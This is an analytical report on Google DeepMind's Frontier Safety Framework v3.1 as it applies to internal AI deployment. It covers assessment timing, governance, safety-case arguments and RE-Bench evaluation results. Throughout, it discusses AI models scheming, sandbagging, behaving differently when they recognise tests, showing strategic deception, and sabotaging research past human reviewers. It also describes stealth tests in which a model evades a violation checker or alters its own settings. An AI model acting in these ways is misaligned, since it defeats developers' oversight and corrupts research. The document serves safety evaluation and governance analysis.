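Suppose Google gives all its engineers a coding assistant whose model has reached acceleration level 1. Under version 3.0, this would have been a large-scale deployment on almost any reading, and Google would have needed a safety case for all of it. Under version 3.1, most of the use would probably not need review, because an engineer fixing a button in a maps app is not enabling a severe threat. But some engineers maintain the software that trains models or controls access to their weights, and their use of the same assistant is high-risk.

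The framework lets Google choose between reviewing the whole deployment and keeping the assistant away from sensitive code until it has approval. Keeping it away would take fewer resources but be difficult to do thoroughly, because software teams share code. A flaw that the assistant introduced into a shared library while working on a harmless app might later end up in the training system.

The next case is an agent that designs training experiments, launches them overnight and decides which results are worth pursuing. Only ten researchers use it, so Google might have called this small scale under version 3.0. Under version 3.1, it falls within one of the two examples of high-risk use, so the requirements depend on the capability level the model has reached. If the model has reached a research level, the team would need a residual risk assessment, a safety case and approval. The team might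 restrict the agent to one computing cluster, cap its computing budget and require a person to approve any change to shared code. Red teamers would then try to get the agent past those limits before the governance function considered the evidence.

If the model had reached only the stealth level, the team would need an assessment and approval, but no safety case. If it had reached neither level, the framework would require no review, even though the agent had the same job and permissions. The company holds that a model below every level cannot contribute substantially to a serious risk. How far this holds depends on how accurately the tests show whether a model has reached a level.

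Finally, suppose five employees spend two weeks testing a new model, stronger than any Google has used before, on old research problems in an isolated environment. This is probably further development, or at least low-risk internal use, and Google needs no approval. It should not need any, since people have to try a model to learn which capability levels it has reached. But if one of the five then asks the model to repair a slow step in the live training system, the use becomes high-risk, even though the model still has only five users.

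Version 3.1 handles this better than version 3.0, under which the whole test might have been exempt because of the number of users. But the new rule would apply only if the model had reached a relevant level, and the employees do not yet know whether it has.

### Use that begins before the assessment

Google DeepMind requires a critical capability assessment, its full check of a model against the levels, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It sets no such deadline for internal deployment. Suppose engineers start using a new model in April, Google assesses it in June, and the public gets it in July. From April to June, the engineers could use it for automated research without breaking the rule, because nobody would have established that it had reached a level. If Google never released the model, this deadline would never apply.

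Such use does happen before a general release. When Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, its engineers had already been using the model for debugging, large-scale code migrations and algorithm design, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Outside the company, Google had by then begun giving it only to selected cyber defenders. This does not prove that Google left a gap, as it may have assessed Argon before those engineers started, though the framework would have allowed it to do so afterwards.

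Earlier versions of the framework were better in this respect. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at fixed intervals of training progress, whether or not it planned to release them. In version 2.0, it still intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Version 3.0 extended safety case reviews to internal use, requiring approval for some uses. But it also tied the main assessment to a model's first external deployment, so Google DeepMind no longer promised to check, independently of any release, whether a model needed that approval.

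Google DeepMind has a partial answer for when engineers move from one version of a model to the next. After a round of post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. They look at its origin, size and scores on general tests, among other things, and may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. If the new version seems to have gained an important ability, they may repeat the full assessment.

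It helps less with a model from an entirely new training run. Google DeepMind describes these checks as aimed mainly at updated versions of a model, and uses them to decide whether an external deployment needs a further assessment. The largest jump in ability is likely to come from a new training run, and the new model has no earlier assessed version of its own to compare it with. Google DeepMind said in version 3.0 that the end of a pre-training run, the earlier and larger stage of training, might also prompt a check, but the description in version 3.1 mentions only post-training. Google says it manages risk throughout a model's development "as appropriate", so it may well test new models earlier than it has to.

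The simplest remedy would be to require a full assessment before the first high-risk internal use. Google could object that testing takes time and would slow research when staff want to use a promising model at once. But for a small external trial with trusted testers, it may already skip the full assessment if the governance function finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a critical capability level. Google could make the same assumption about new models used for automated research until it had tested them. Safe uses could then begin early, and the delay would fall on the uses that could do the most harm.

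### When the acceleration level comes too late

The other delay comes from the definition of acceleration level 1, which a model meets only after it has sped up AI progress. Suppose researchers start using a model for training experiments in January. By September, Google's records show a clear acceleration, and in October the company concludes that the model has reached the level. It finishes the safety case and review in December. By then the model has been doing high-risk work for 11 months and has helped to build a successor, which finished training in August.

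The rule forbids high-risk deployment before approval, but this deployment was already under way when the rule began to apply. Google could suspend the use from October to December, and a strict reading of "only after" suggests it should. But a suspension would disrupt the work of the half of the research staff who depended on the tool, and the framework contains no instruction to suspend it. The hold in version 1.0 would have been useful here.

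The alert threshold is supposed to give an earlier warning, and it does not have to be based on test scores. If the company set the threshold at a 20 per cent speed-up and regarded 50 per cent as substantial, the alert might come in May, and staff would have several months to prepare. They would have less time if the model were also speeding up its own improvement.

However, an alert requires a much weaker response than a critical level does. Staff must draw up a response plan, but they don't need to write a safety case or get approval for internal use. Google DeepMind allows the plan to include moving the alert threshold if the company thinks the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. Moving the threshold can be right if it was badly placed, but doing so repeatedly would remove the warning.

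Alert thresholds can reduce this delay if Google measures its progress continuously and begins work on the safety case as soon as an alert appears. They do little about use that begins before the assessment, because a model cannot set off an alert based on test scores until somebody tests it. Automation level 1 and the stealth level partly avoid the late trigger, since both concern what a model can do. A capable research model might reach the stealth level first and so face a review before anyone had shown that progress was accelerating, but only if Google tested it in time. The stealth level also has no alert threshold, because Google DeepMind sets those only for critical levels.

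### Who gives the approval

Much depends on the governance function, but Google DeepMind says very little about it. Version 3.1 of the framework covers governance in a single paragraph, which describes the internal structure as well established and comprehensive and mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". The paragraph doesn't name any governance body or give an example of a decision.

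The *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* commentary is favourable overall. Its author welcomes the tracked levels because they start risk management before harm could become severe, approves of the stronger security, and finds the process easier to follow. But the author calls the governance section thin because it doesn't say who makes each decision, who could stop a deployment, or how Google settles disputes between teams or escalates them to senior managers. The author also criticises the limited role of outsiders, since Google DeepMind says it may involve external experts as needed without saying when, how, or with what information. The commentary does not discuss the change from "large scale" to "high-risk". GovAI publishes such posts as the views of individual team members.

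Google DeepMind was more specific in version 2.0 (February 2025), where it named three bodies that might approve response plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. The list was loose, because the company wrote "such as" and "and/or", and it did not say which council would judge a safety case. Still, outsiders knew which bodies to ask about. The names disappeared in version 3.0 and did not return with the new governance section.

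Google could answer the commentator's questions without naming anybody. For example, it could say whether the people who approve a high-risk use are independent of the team that wants it. That independence matters more for internal use than for a public launch, because the research managers who would benefit from a faster model may be senior to the staff who assess it. Google has some reason to leave its organisation chart out of a public document, since committees merge and change their names, and it may have detailed internal rules that it does not publish.

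Google has recently reorganised that staff. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Quartz's reporting, Google was moving about 90 specialists who assess model risks from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its department for government relations, lobbying and public policy, with the transfer due by early September 2026. Several members of the team worried that the move could limit their independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team and co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0, said its work would not change and it would keep its access to Google DeepMind. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

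The report mentions the team's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on how chatbots affect their users, but not machine learning R&D, so the move may not affect who approves automated research inside Google. If the governance function does rely on this team, some of the people who assess a risky use now report to a department that represents the company's interests to governments. They would be further from the research managers, which could make it easier to refuse the managers' requests, but they would also be further from the models.

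## What would a safety case for internal use have to show?

Google DeepMind has published one worked example of a safety case for a model used inside the company. Phuong and colleagues wrote it in 2025, four months before the framework first required one for any internal use. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Version 3.1 of the framework still cites their paper in its definition of a safety case, so the paper is the best public guide to what Google's staff might write.

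### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers have since adopted them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Under the definition quoted there, a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model used as a coding assistant by one Google team would therefore not cover the same model running experiments for another team.

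Suppose engineers claim that a lift will not fall if its cable snaps. Their evidence is that the brakes held in 200 tests, and their argument explains why those tests resemble a real accident. If every test used an empty lift, someone could object that the brakes might fail under a full load. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The engineers can answer it with more tests or narrow their claim to empty lifts, but the narrower claim would not show that the lift is safe for passengers.

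Evidence about AI models is more varied. The categories in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) include behavioural tests, comparisons with other systems, structured expert judgement, and mechanistic evidence, which explains how a model produces its behaviour.

### What Google's staff may weigh

For machine learning R&D, Google DeepMind gives several examples of factors that staff could consider, including how well the safeguards work against a model of this ability, the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave well or badly), the number and severity of past incidents, and the scope of the deployment.

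For weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, the company's staff may consider what other companies' public models can already do, because withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little. The company omits this factor for sabotage, which makes sense because a rival's model has no bearing on whether Google's own agent will spoil an experiment.

Google DeepMind also lets the factors offset one another, so safeguards can be weaker if the record suggests that misalignment is unlikely. But if a stealthy model had misled its testers about its propensities, staff would also build safeguards too weak to contain it, and both protections would fail because of the same mistake.

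### Unable, prevented or unwilling

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes three main ways a developer can argue that a model is safe: inability, control and trustworthiness.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, and supports this with tests that the model fails. Staff must also show that they tried seriously to get the model's best performance and that the model was not sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

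In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm and may attempt it, but argues that its safeguards would stop it. Staff need to test those safeguards against determined attempts to defeat them. They also need records showing that the safeguards work in the real deployment as they did in the tests.

A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not try to cause harm. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to support this, because a model could behave well only when it thinks people are watching. Staff would also need reason to believe it would keep behaving well in situations unlike any they have tested.

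Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improve. Inability arguments weaken first, because every gain in ability undermines them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) considered inability arguments relatively well established and found no well-established methods for supporting the others. By August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that inability arguments would probably stop working for the most capable systems (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). They pointed to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also knew of no published case that rested on a model being aligned well enough to be harmless in any setting.

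Once the rule applies, Google can no longer make part of the inability argument. A model at acceleration level 1 has already sped up AI progress, so Google cannot argue that it is bad at research. Google could still argue that the model is too poor at deception to sabotage the research unnoticed. That argument is harder to defend if the model has also reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, because Google would be saying that the model could not cause severe harm while admitting that it might significantly undermine human control.

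Control arguments should last longer, but they weaken as models produce more work than people can check and find unforeseen ways around safeguards. Trustworthiness arguments are attractive for the strongest systems because they do not depend on keeping the model weak, but the evidence for them may get worse as models become better at recognising tests. In his commentary on Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi reports that the model is much more aware of being evaluated, and he finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

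Google is already collecting evidence for more than one kind of argument. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Argon separately covers capability levels, control measures and the model's alignment. It also includes a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks and discusses the assessment's key assumptions.

### The published argument about scheming

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument by Phuong and colleagues into two claims. The first is that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require proving that the model is aligned.

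Phuong and colleagues set a high bar for stealth by comparing models with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill to do so. They divide situational awareness into knowing facts about AI models and their deployment, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out new information. Their evidence for the second branch was five stealth tests and 11 tests of situational awareness.

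They also listed reasons for doubt. A model might act faster than its overseers can respond, get more chances to do harm than any employee, or write code too advanced for reviewers to understand. A developer might watch its AI less closely than its staff because close supervision is expensive. The tests might be too hard or too specific, so a model that failed them might still be capable of sabotage in a real laboratory. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and better supporting software might later bring out abilities that the tests missed. They limited the argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within four months.

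The objections about speed and weaker supervision matter most, because they concern Google's oversight rather than the model. If Google supervised its agents loosely, a model could cause harm with much less than top human-level stealth, and the tests would be using too high a threshold. For this reason, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the published inability argument is really a control argument.

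### What the independent reviewers found

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments that draws on practice in safety-critical industries. To counter confirmation bias among the people who write a safety case, they set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and giving it a chance to comment on a draft.

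The reviewers first asked what the case covered and found several basic terms undefined. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own thresholds, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.

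This last gap affects the evidence because the tests mostly examined the model alone, while an agent at work receives information from its instructions, files and earlier sessions. If the surrounding software supplies the details of its situation, the agent may not need to work them out. The reviewers also noted that a series of steps could add up to something harmful even if each step looked harmless.

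They then looked for cases where severe harm had needed no stealth and no skilled saboteur. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

These examples are limited evidence. Both were accidents, whereas Phuong and colleagues were writing about deliberate scheming, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But CrowdStrike shows that one accepted change in a critical place can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a saboteur with that kind of access would need to deceive reviewers only once.

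The test evidence was also narrower than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one pattern. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these particular tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked the abilities needed to cause harm in a real deployment. They also objected to the lack of measures against sandbagging.

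The reviewers added that no amount of this kind of testing could give the assurance expected of systems that might cause severe harm, typically a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a system passes *n* independent, realistic trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so reaching one in a billion would take about three billion trials. A research agent may not need to meet that standard, but Google would still have to decide what standard it should meet and choose evidence that could show it does.

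Another objection is that the argument may not hold for long. It depends on models lacking situational awareness, planning and a grasp of what other people are thinking, but these abilities make a model more useful, so Google is working to improve them. The reviewers recommend that developers say what would make a safety case expire. Their own review took three months, and Phuong and colleagues expected the argument to hold for four. The reviewers left open whether a review could be done much faster.

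They made other recommendations to developers. A safety case should identify the decision it supports and describe the complete system, including the people who oversee it. Developers should analyse how human error, as well as misalignment, could cause harm, and estimate the risk that remains if they leave a defeater unanswered. The company should write the safety case itself, because it takes responsibility for the decision. If evidence must stay confidential, the company should say that it exists and let trusted reviewers examine it.

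The reviewers said they held the paper to the standard for a real deployment decision without knowing whether Google had used it for one. If it was only a research exercise, some of the criticism is too harsh. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. But their standard is the right one for a safety case written under the current rule, because such a case would inform a real decision.

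### An illustration: a research agent inside Google

In their paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started with the inability argument by Phuong and colleagues, then relied mainly on controls and planned to remove the inability part. The draft covered three months, and the agent would lose permission to add code if the company changed the model without validating it again. They listed 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved, and eventually changed the decision from deploying the agent to continuing to invest in the controls and the evidence.

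Google's case might look similar. In this hypothetical sketch, the model behind the agent from the earlier example, which designs and runs training experiments for ten researchers, has reached acceleration level 1. The main claim might be that this team's use of this version of the agent on one computing cluster will not raise the likelihood of severe harm above a stated level over the next three months.

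| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can act only on the systems named in the case | Access records; attempts by testers to get past the limits | Other teams copy its code into systems outside the case |
| Staff would notice sabotage in time to stop it | Exercises with deliberately planted flaws | Real sabotage is subtler than the planted flaws |
| The agent is unlikely to attempt sabotage | Behaviour in tests and in ordinary work; past incidents | The agent behaves differently when it recognises a test |
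| Staff can undo any damage | Independent repeats of important experiments | A successor has already trained on the faulty results |

The evidence for access limits would probably be the strongest, because engineers can check permissions directly. The evidence that reviewers would notice sabotage would be much weaker. Suppose staff plant 50 flaws and reviewers find 47, or 94 per cent. If the agent then introduced 20 flaws and reviewers had the same chance of catching each one, they would catch all 20 only about 29 per cent of the time (0.94 to the power of 20).

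That calculation may be too pessimistic, since the reviewers would have only a 6 per cent chance of missing the first flaw, and catching it might end the deployment. A saboteur would rarely get a second attempt if staff suspended the agent after every suspicious flaw, but every research agent makes honest mistakes, so this would make the agent nearly useless. If staff instead assumed each flaw was an honest mistake and fixed it, a saboteur could keep trying. The safety case would need a rule for telling sabotage from honest mistakes, and evidence that the rule works.

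Evidence of the agent's good intentions would also be thin. A new model has no track record, and its predecessor's clean record may not carry over to a model with different abilities. The small number of users is little reassurance, because ten people's experiments could shape a model that millions later use.

The agent could also influence the evidence in its own safety case if Google's engineers use the same model to write test software or summarise logs. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a separate risk. They also propose that decision-makers show that they can explain and challenge the argument themselves, and predict how the system would behave. They designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

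The table omits one of the threats that Google DeepMind itself identifies. An honest and reliable agent could still speed up research until overseers could not keep pace, and none of the four supporting claims would address that. Google would need to set out how much acceleration its overseers could manage and what it would do if research went faster than that. The published example provides no template for this part, because Phuong and colleagues dealt only with scheming.

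## What have tests of Gemini models found about AI research ability?

Google needs a safety case for automated research only once a model reaches a research level, so it matters a lot how the company decides that a model has not reached one. In the assessments it published between June 2025 and February 2026, all its evidence on research ability came from one benchmark, RE-Bench. Over that period, the average score of Gemini models rose from below the human standard to about a quarter above it. Each time, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below, or probably below, both research levels.

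### How Google runs RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the model being tested has to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing the resulting model. In Restricted Architecture MLM, it has to build a language model without basic operations such as division and exponentiation, which rules out the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Google's averages cover only five tasks because it leaves out Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, which need internet access that Google does not allow for security reasons.

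The model works as an agent inside a scaffold, software that lets it plan, run code and read the results. Google DeepMind uses METR's scaffold with minimal changes. In its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, it allowed the agent 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts.

Google runs each task 24 times to help estimate how much of a score is luck. A program draws 16 of the 24 runs at random, notes the best score among them, and repeats the draw many times. The spread of these best scores gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, a method called bootstrapping. Google uses the best score because the agent can usually see how well it has done, so someone with 32 hours could make 16 attempts and keep the best. The Scaling Law Experiment task hides the score from the agent, so Google averages the runs instead.

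Taking the best of 16 favours the model. Suppose three of the 24 runs find an excellent solution and the other 21 make no progress. If the program can draw the same run more than once, as is usual in bootstrapping, a draw of 16 will include at least one excellent run about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.875 to the power of 16), so the model would usually get full credit for a solution that it misses seven times out of eight. Even a solution found in only one run would appear in about half the draws.

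This is fair for research where a result is quick to measure, such as how fast a script runs. It is less fair where checking an attempt takes as long as making it, which is often the case when judging whether an experiment supports a conclusion. For a safety test, though, overrating the model is better than underrating it.

### Working through a score

Google converts each result into a score that it can compare with human work. The formula appears in Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report from June 2025:

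score = (y − s) / (r − s)

Here y is the model's result, s is the result of a valid but poor example solution given to the model, and r is the result of a reference solution by the task's creator. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the example and 1 if it matches the reference.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports run times for one task, Optimize LLM Foundry. The fine-tuning script originally took 300 seconds. The human reference solution cut this to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human score, which matches the ratio of the two times.

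The formula gives a different answer from Google DeepMind's 2. If the 300-second script is the poor example solution, the score is (47 − 300) / (94 − 300), or about 1.23. If Google DeepMind scored speed in runs per hour instead of time, the score would be about 2.46. Google DeepMind does not explain how it arrived at 2, so it may have used another conversion or simply compared the 47-second and 94-second times.

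The difference affects whether the model's average suggests that it is a good researcher or just very good at making code run faster. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, or 6.35 points in total over five tasks if Google took a simple mean. If this task contributed 2 points, the other four averaged about 1.09, and roughly three quarters of the model's lead over the human reference came from one script. If it contributed 1.23, the other four averaged 1.28 and the lead was broad. If it contributed 2.46, the model fell slightly short of the reference on the rest.

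The choice of units also limits the maximum score. If Google applied the formula to seconds, a script that took no time would score only 1.46.

### Results by model

| Model | Evidence | Finding on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | RE-Bench: best runs at 50–125% of the best human solutions; average below the human baseline | Below the alert threshold; automation level not reached, acceleration level "likely" not reached |
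| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | RE-Bench average of 0.96 | Below the alert threshold; automation level not reached, acceleration level "likely" not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | RE-Bench average of 1.04 | "Substantially below" the alert threshold; neither level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode (February 2026) | RE-Bench average of 1.27 | Below the alert threshold; neither level reached |
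| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Broader assessment of the risks from AI research | Some components of research becoming automated, with people still involved; no significant end-to-end acceleration |

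The scores are not strictly comparable. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning at once, but does not mention using it for Gemini 3 Pro's score. Part of the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may therefore come from the extra reasoning. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro and came out only three months later, so Google got a sizeable gain without starting from an entirely new model.

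Average scores also hide uneven progress across tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on some tasks, particularly Restricted Architecture MLM, and worse on others. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, but about the same on the other three tasks.

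Google does not give the number for its alert threshold in any of the four documents that report these RE-Bench results. In June 2025, Google said the threshold was a specific average score across all the tasks, higher than human performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27, which was below the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27 unless Google has since moved it.

That leaves a wide range. Google would reach a threshold of 1.3 with about an eighth of the gain it made between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a threshold of 2 with about three times that gain. Without the number, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold leaves enough of a margin. Google would lose very little by publishing it, because the number, unlike a detailed account of how to build a biological weapon, would not help anyone do harm.

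### The Flash models

Google DeepMind did not publish RE-Bench scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.6 Flash, which belong to its faster and cheaper line of models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company relied instead on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most generally capable model. It judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers, so it was also unlikely to reach any critical level. Two months later, the company applied the same reasoning to 3.6 Flash.

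There is a good practical case for this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its published cards, lists four main Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, and fully assessing each would have taken a lot of staff time. The company also compared both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it had compared each model only with the previous one, many small gains could have added up unnoticed.

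Gemini 3.6 Flash looks considerably better at machine learning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives scores on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, of 42.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49.7 per cent for 3.5 Flash and 63.9 per cent for 3.6 Flash. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 per cent.

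These results do not show that 3.6 Flash was near a research level. MLE-Bench is a different test from RE-Bench. Google DeepMind also used Deep Think mode when it checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's research ability, while the comparison with 3.6 Flash may have used the ordinary mode. But an increase of that size is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model shows no material increase in the areas the framework covers, one of which is machine learning R&D. A RE-Bench run on 3.6 Flash would have helped settle the question. If Google did one, it should have published the score.

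### Do low scores rule out both research levels?

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to rule out both levels. It argued that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of AI researchers' work, so a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully while its performance on the benchmark "remains low". It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro could not automate a team's work, and inferred from this that the model could not yet substantially accelerate progress either.

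The argument works well for automation. A research team's job includes well-defined exercises like those in RE-Bench and many tasks that are much harder, so a model that fails the exercises will not replace the team.

RE-Bench is less useful for judging acceleration, because it tests a model working alone, and a model that can't work alone may still speed people up. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten hours, five of which go on writing and debugging code. If a model's help cuts the coding to one hour, the experiment takes six hours. The researcher is working about 1.7 times as fast, even though the same model might have finished nothing without a person to correct it.

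In June 2025, Google said that it had no dedicated tests for the acceleration level and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "likely" not reached it. By November, Google said without qualification that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level, although the benchmark was the same. Google DeepMind had changed the definition in between, so that a model now has to have actually sped up progress. This makes the unqualified answer easier to defend, since a new model has had little time to speed anything up. But the best evidence for it would be Google's own research records, and Google cited the RE-Bench score instead.

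The bigger problem with the words "remains low" is that the November report gave neither Gemini 3 Pro's average nor the value of the alert threshold. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported the average as 1.04, slightly better than the human reference, so "low" must have meant low compared with the threshold.

Google can defend a threshold above human performance. In June 2025, it explained that RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so it expected AI systems to match people on them especially easily. This is a good reason not to be alarmed when a model passes the human reference. Making a script run faster than a human expert can doesn't show that a model can judge which script is worth the effort, or what to do if the whole approach is wrong.

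However, the same reasoning means that a high score leaves open whether a model can automate AI research, and raising the threshold does not help much. Once Gemini models were beating the reference on average, RE-Bench could no longer rule out automation as the argument required. The 0.96 from August 2025 is therefore better evidence that a model was below the capability level than anything Google published over the following six months, even though the later models were probably below it too.

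Google DeepMind dealt with the same problem sooner in its hacking tests. It expected the old challenges to become too easy, so it had a harder set ready by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro. For AI research, it was still publishing results from the same five tasks in February 2026.

### Outside tests of research sabotage

Besides RE-Bench, which measures research ability, separate tests measure whether a model could sabotage research. The outside testers who judged Gemini 3 Pro unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research also found that it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. Google DeepMind's experts agreed, and added that the model could not yet reliably carry out such a plan from start to finish without intervention.

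Google DeepMind published these conclusions without scores, so it is hard to tell how close the model came to succeeding consistently. The model's inconsistency is reassuring only if somebody recognises the failed attempts as sabotage.

Outside testers also checked whether the model would deceive users or developers about what it had done, and whether it would sabotage research in mock-ups of Google's internal AI work when nobody was monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts thought this might occasionally affect users but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The company gave no separate result for the mock-ups, the tests most relevant to internal use.

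The evidence on earlier models is more limited. An outside group tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it about as capable of scheming as other models and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. The group's sabotage tests involved overt actions against other language models, which are very different from covertly spoiling an experiment. Outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for deception was still under way when Google released the model.

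Google DeepMind does not name the testers. thezvi finds it disappointing that the public knows so little about this work, and argues that named testers could confirm the basic facts when a model comes out, even if their full reports took longer. This seems right. Google DeepMind says that the groups work independently and choose their own methods, but readers currently have to trust that the testers are competent and that Google summarizes their findings accurately.

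### Stealth and situational awareness scores

Google DeepMind runs its own tests of the abilities a model would need to get away with sabotage. In the stealth challenges, the model must achieve a hidden objective without raising suspicion. In one, it works in customer support and can handle more requests by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises the model when it finds one. In the situational awareness challenges, the model has to work out something about its own circumstances and act on it. For example, it may have to write a longer answer than a setting allows, which it can do only by finding and changing the setting.

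| Model | Stealth challenges solved | Situational awareness challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | No total given; almost 100% success on three challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved |

Deep Think's score of one out of four on the stealth challenges is equivalent to Gemini 2.5 Pro's two out of five, because Google DeepMind dropped a challenge that earlier models had solved and assumed Deep Think would solve it too. However, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth challenge, Oversight Pattern.

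Situational awareness improved faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded at eight of the 11 challenges, even with 50 attempts at each. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could almost always solve three challenges that no earlier model had solved, including the one about the limit on long answers. Google DeepMind still judged the model to be below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent. Deep Think mode may again account for some of the gain.

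### What five short tasks leave out

RE-Bench's designers chose tasks on which a human expert could make significant progress in eight hours, while a real research project can last for months. The tasks also need very little preparation, and Google DeepMind points out that this makes them simpler for a model than the full range of modern AI research. By contrast, a new member of a research team may spend weeks learning how the existing code works before changing any of it.

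The tasks also come with a goal, and usually a score that the agent can check as it works. Researchers have to choose their own goals and often argue about how to measure success. They share computing power with other teams and sometimes have to abandon six months of work. The reference solution is one person's answer to one exercise, so beating it is weak evidence that a model could do all this.

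Each of the five tasks counts for a fifth of the average. A model that improved from 1 to 2 on one task and scored the same on the others would raise its average by 0.2, nearly as much as the increase from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

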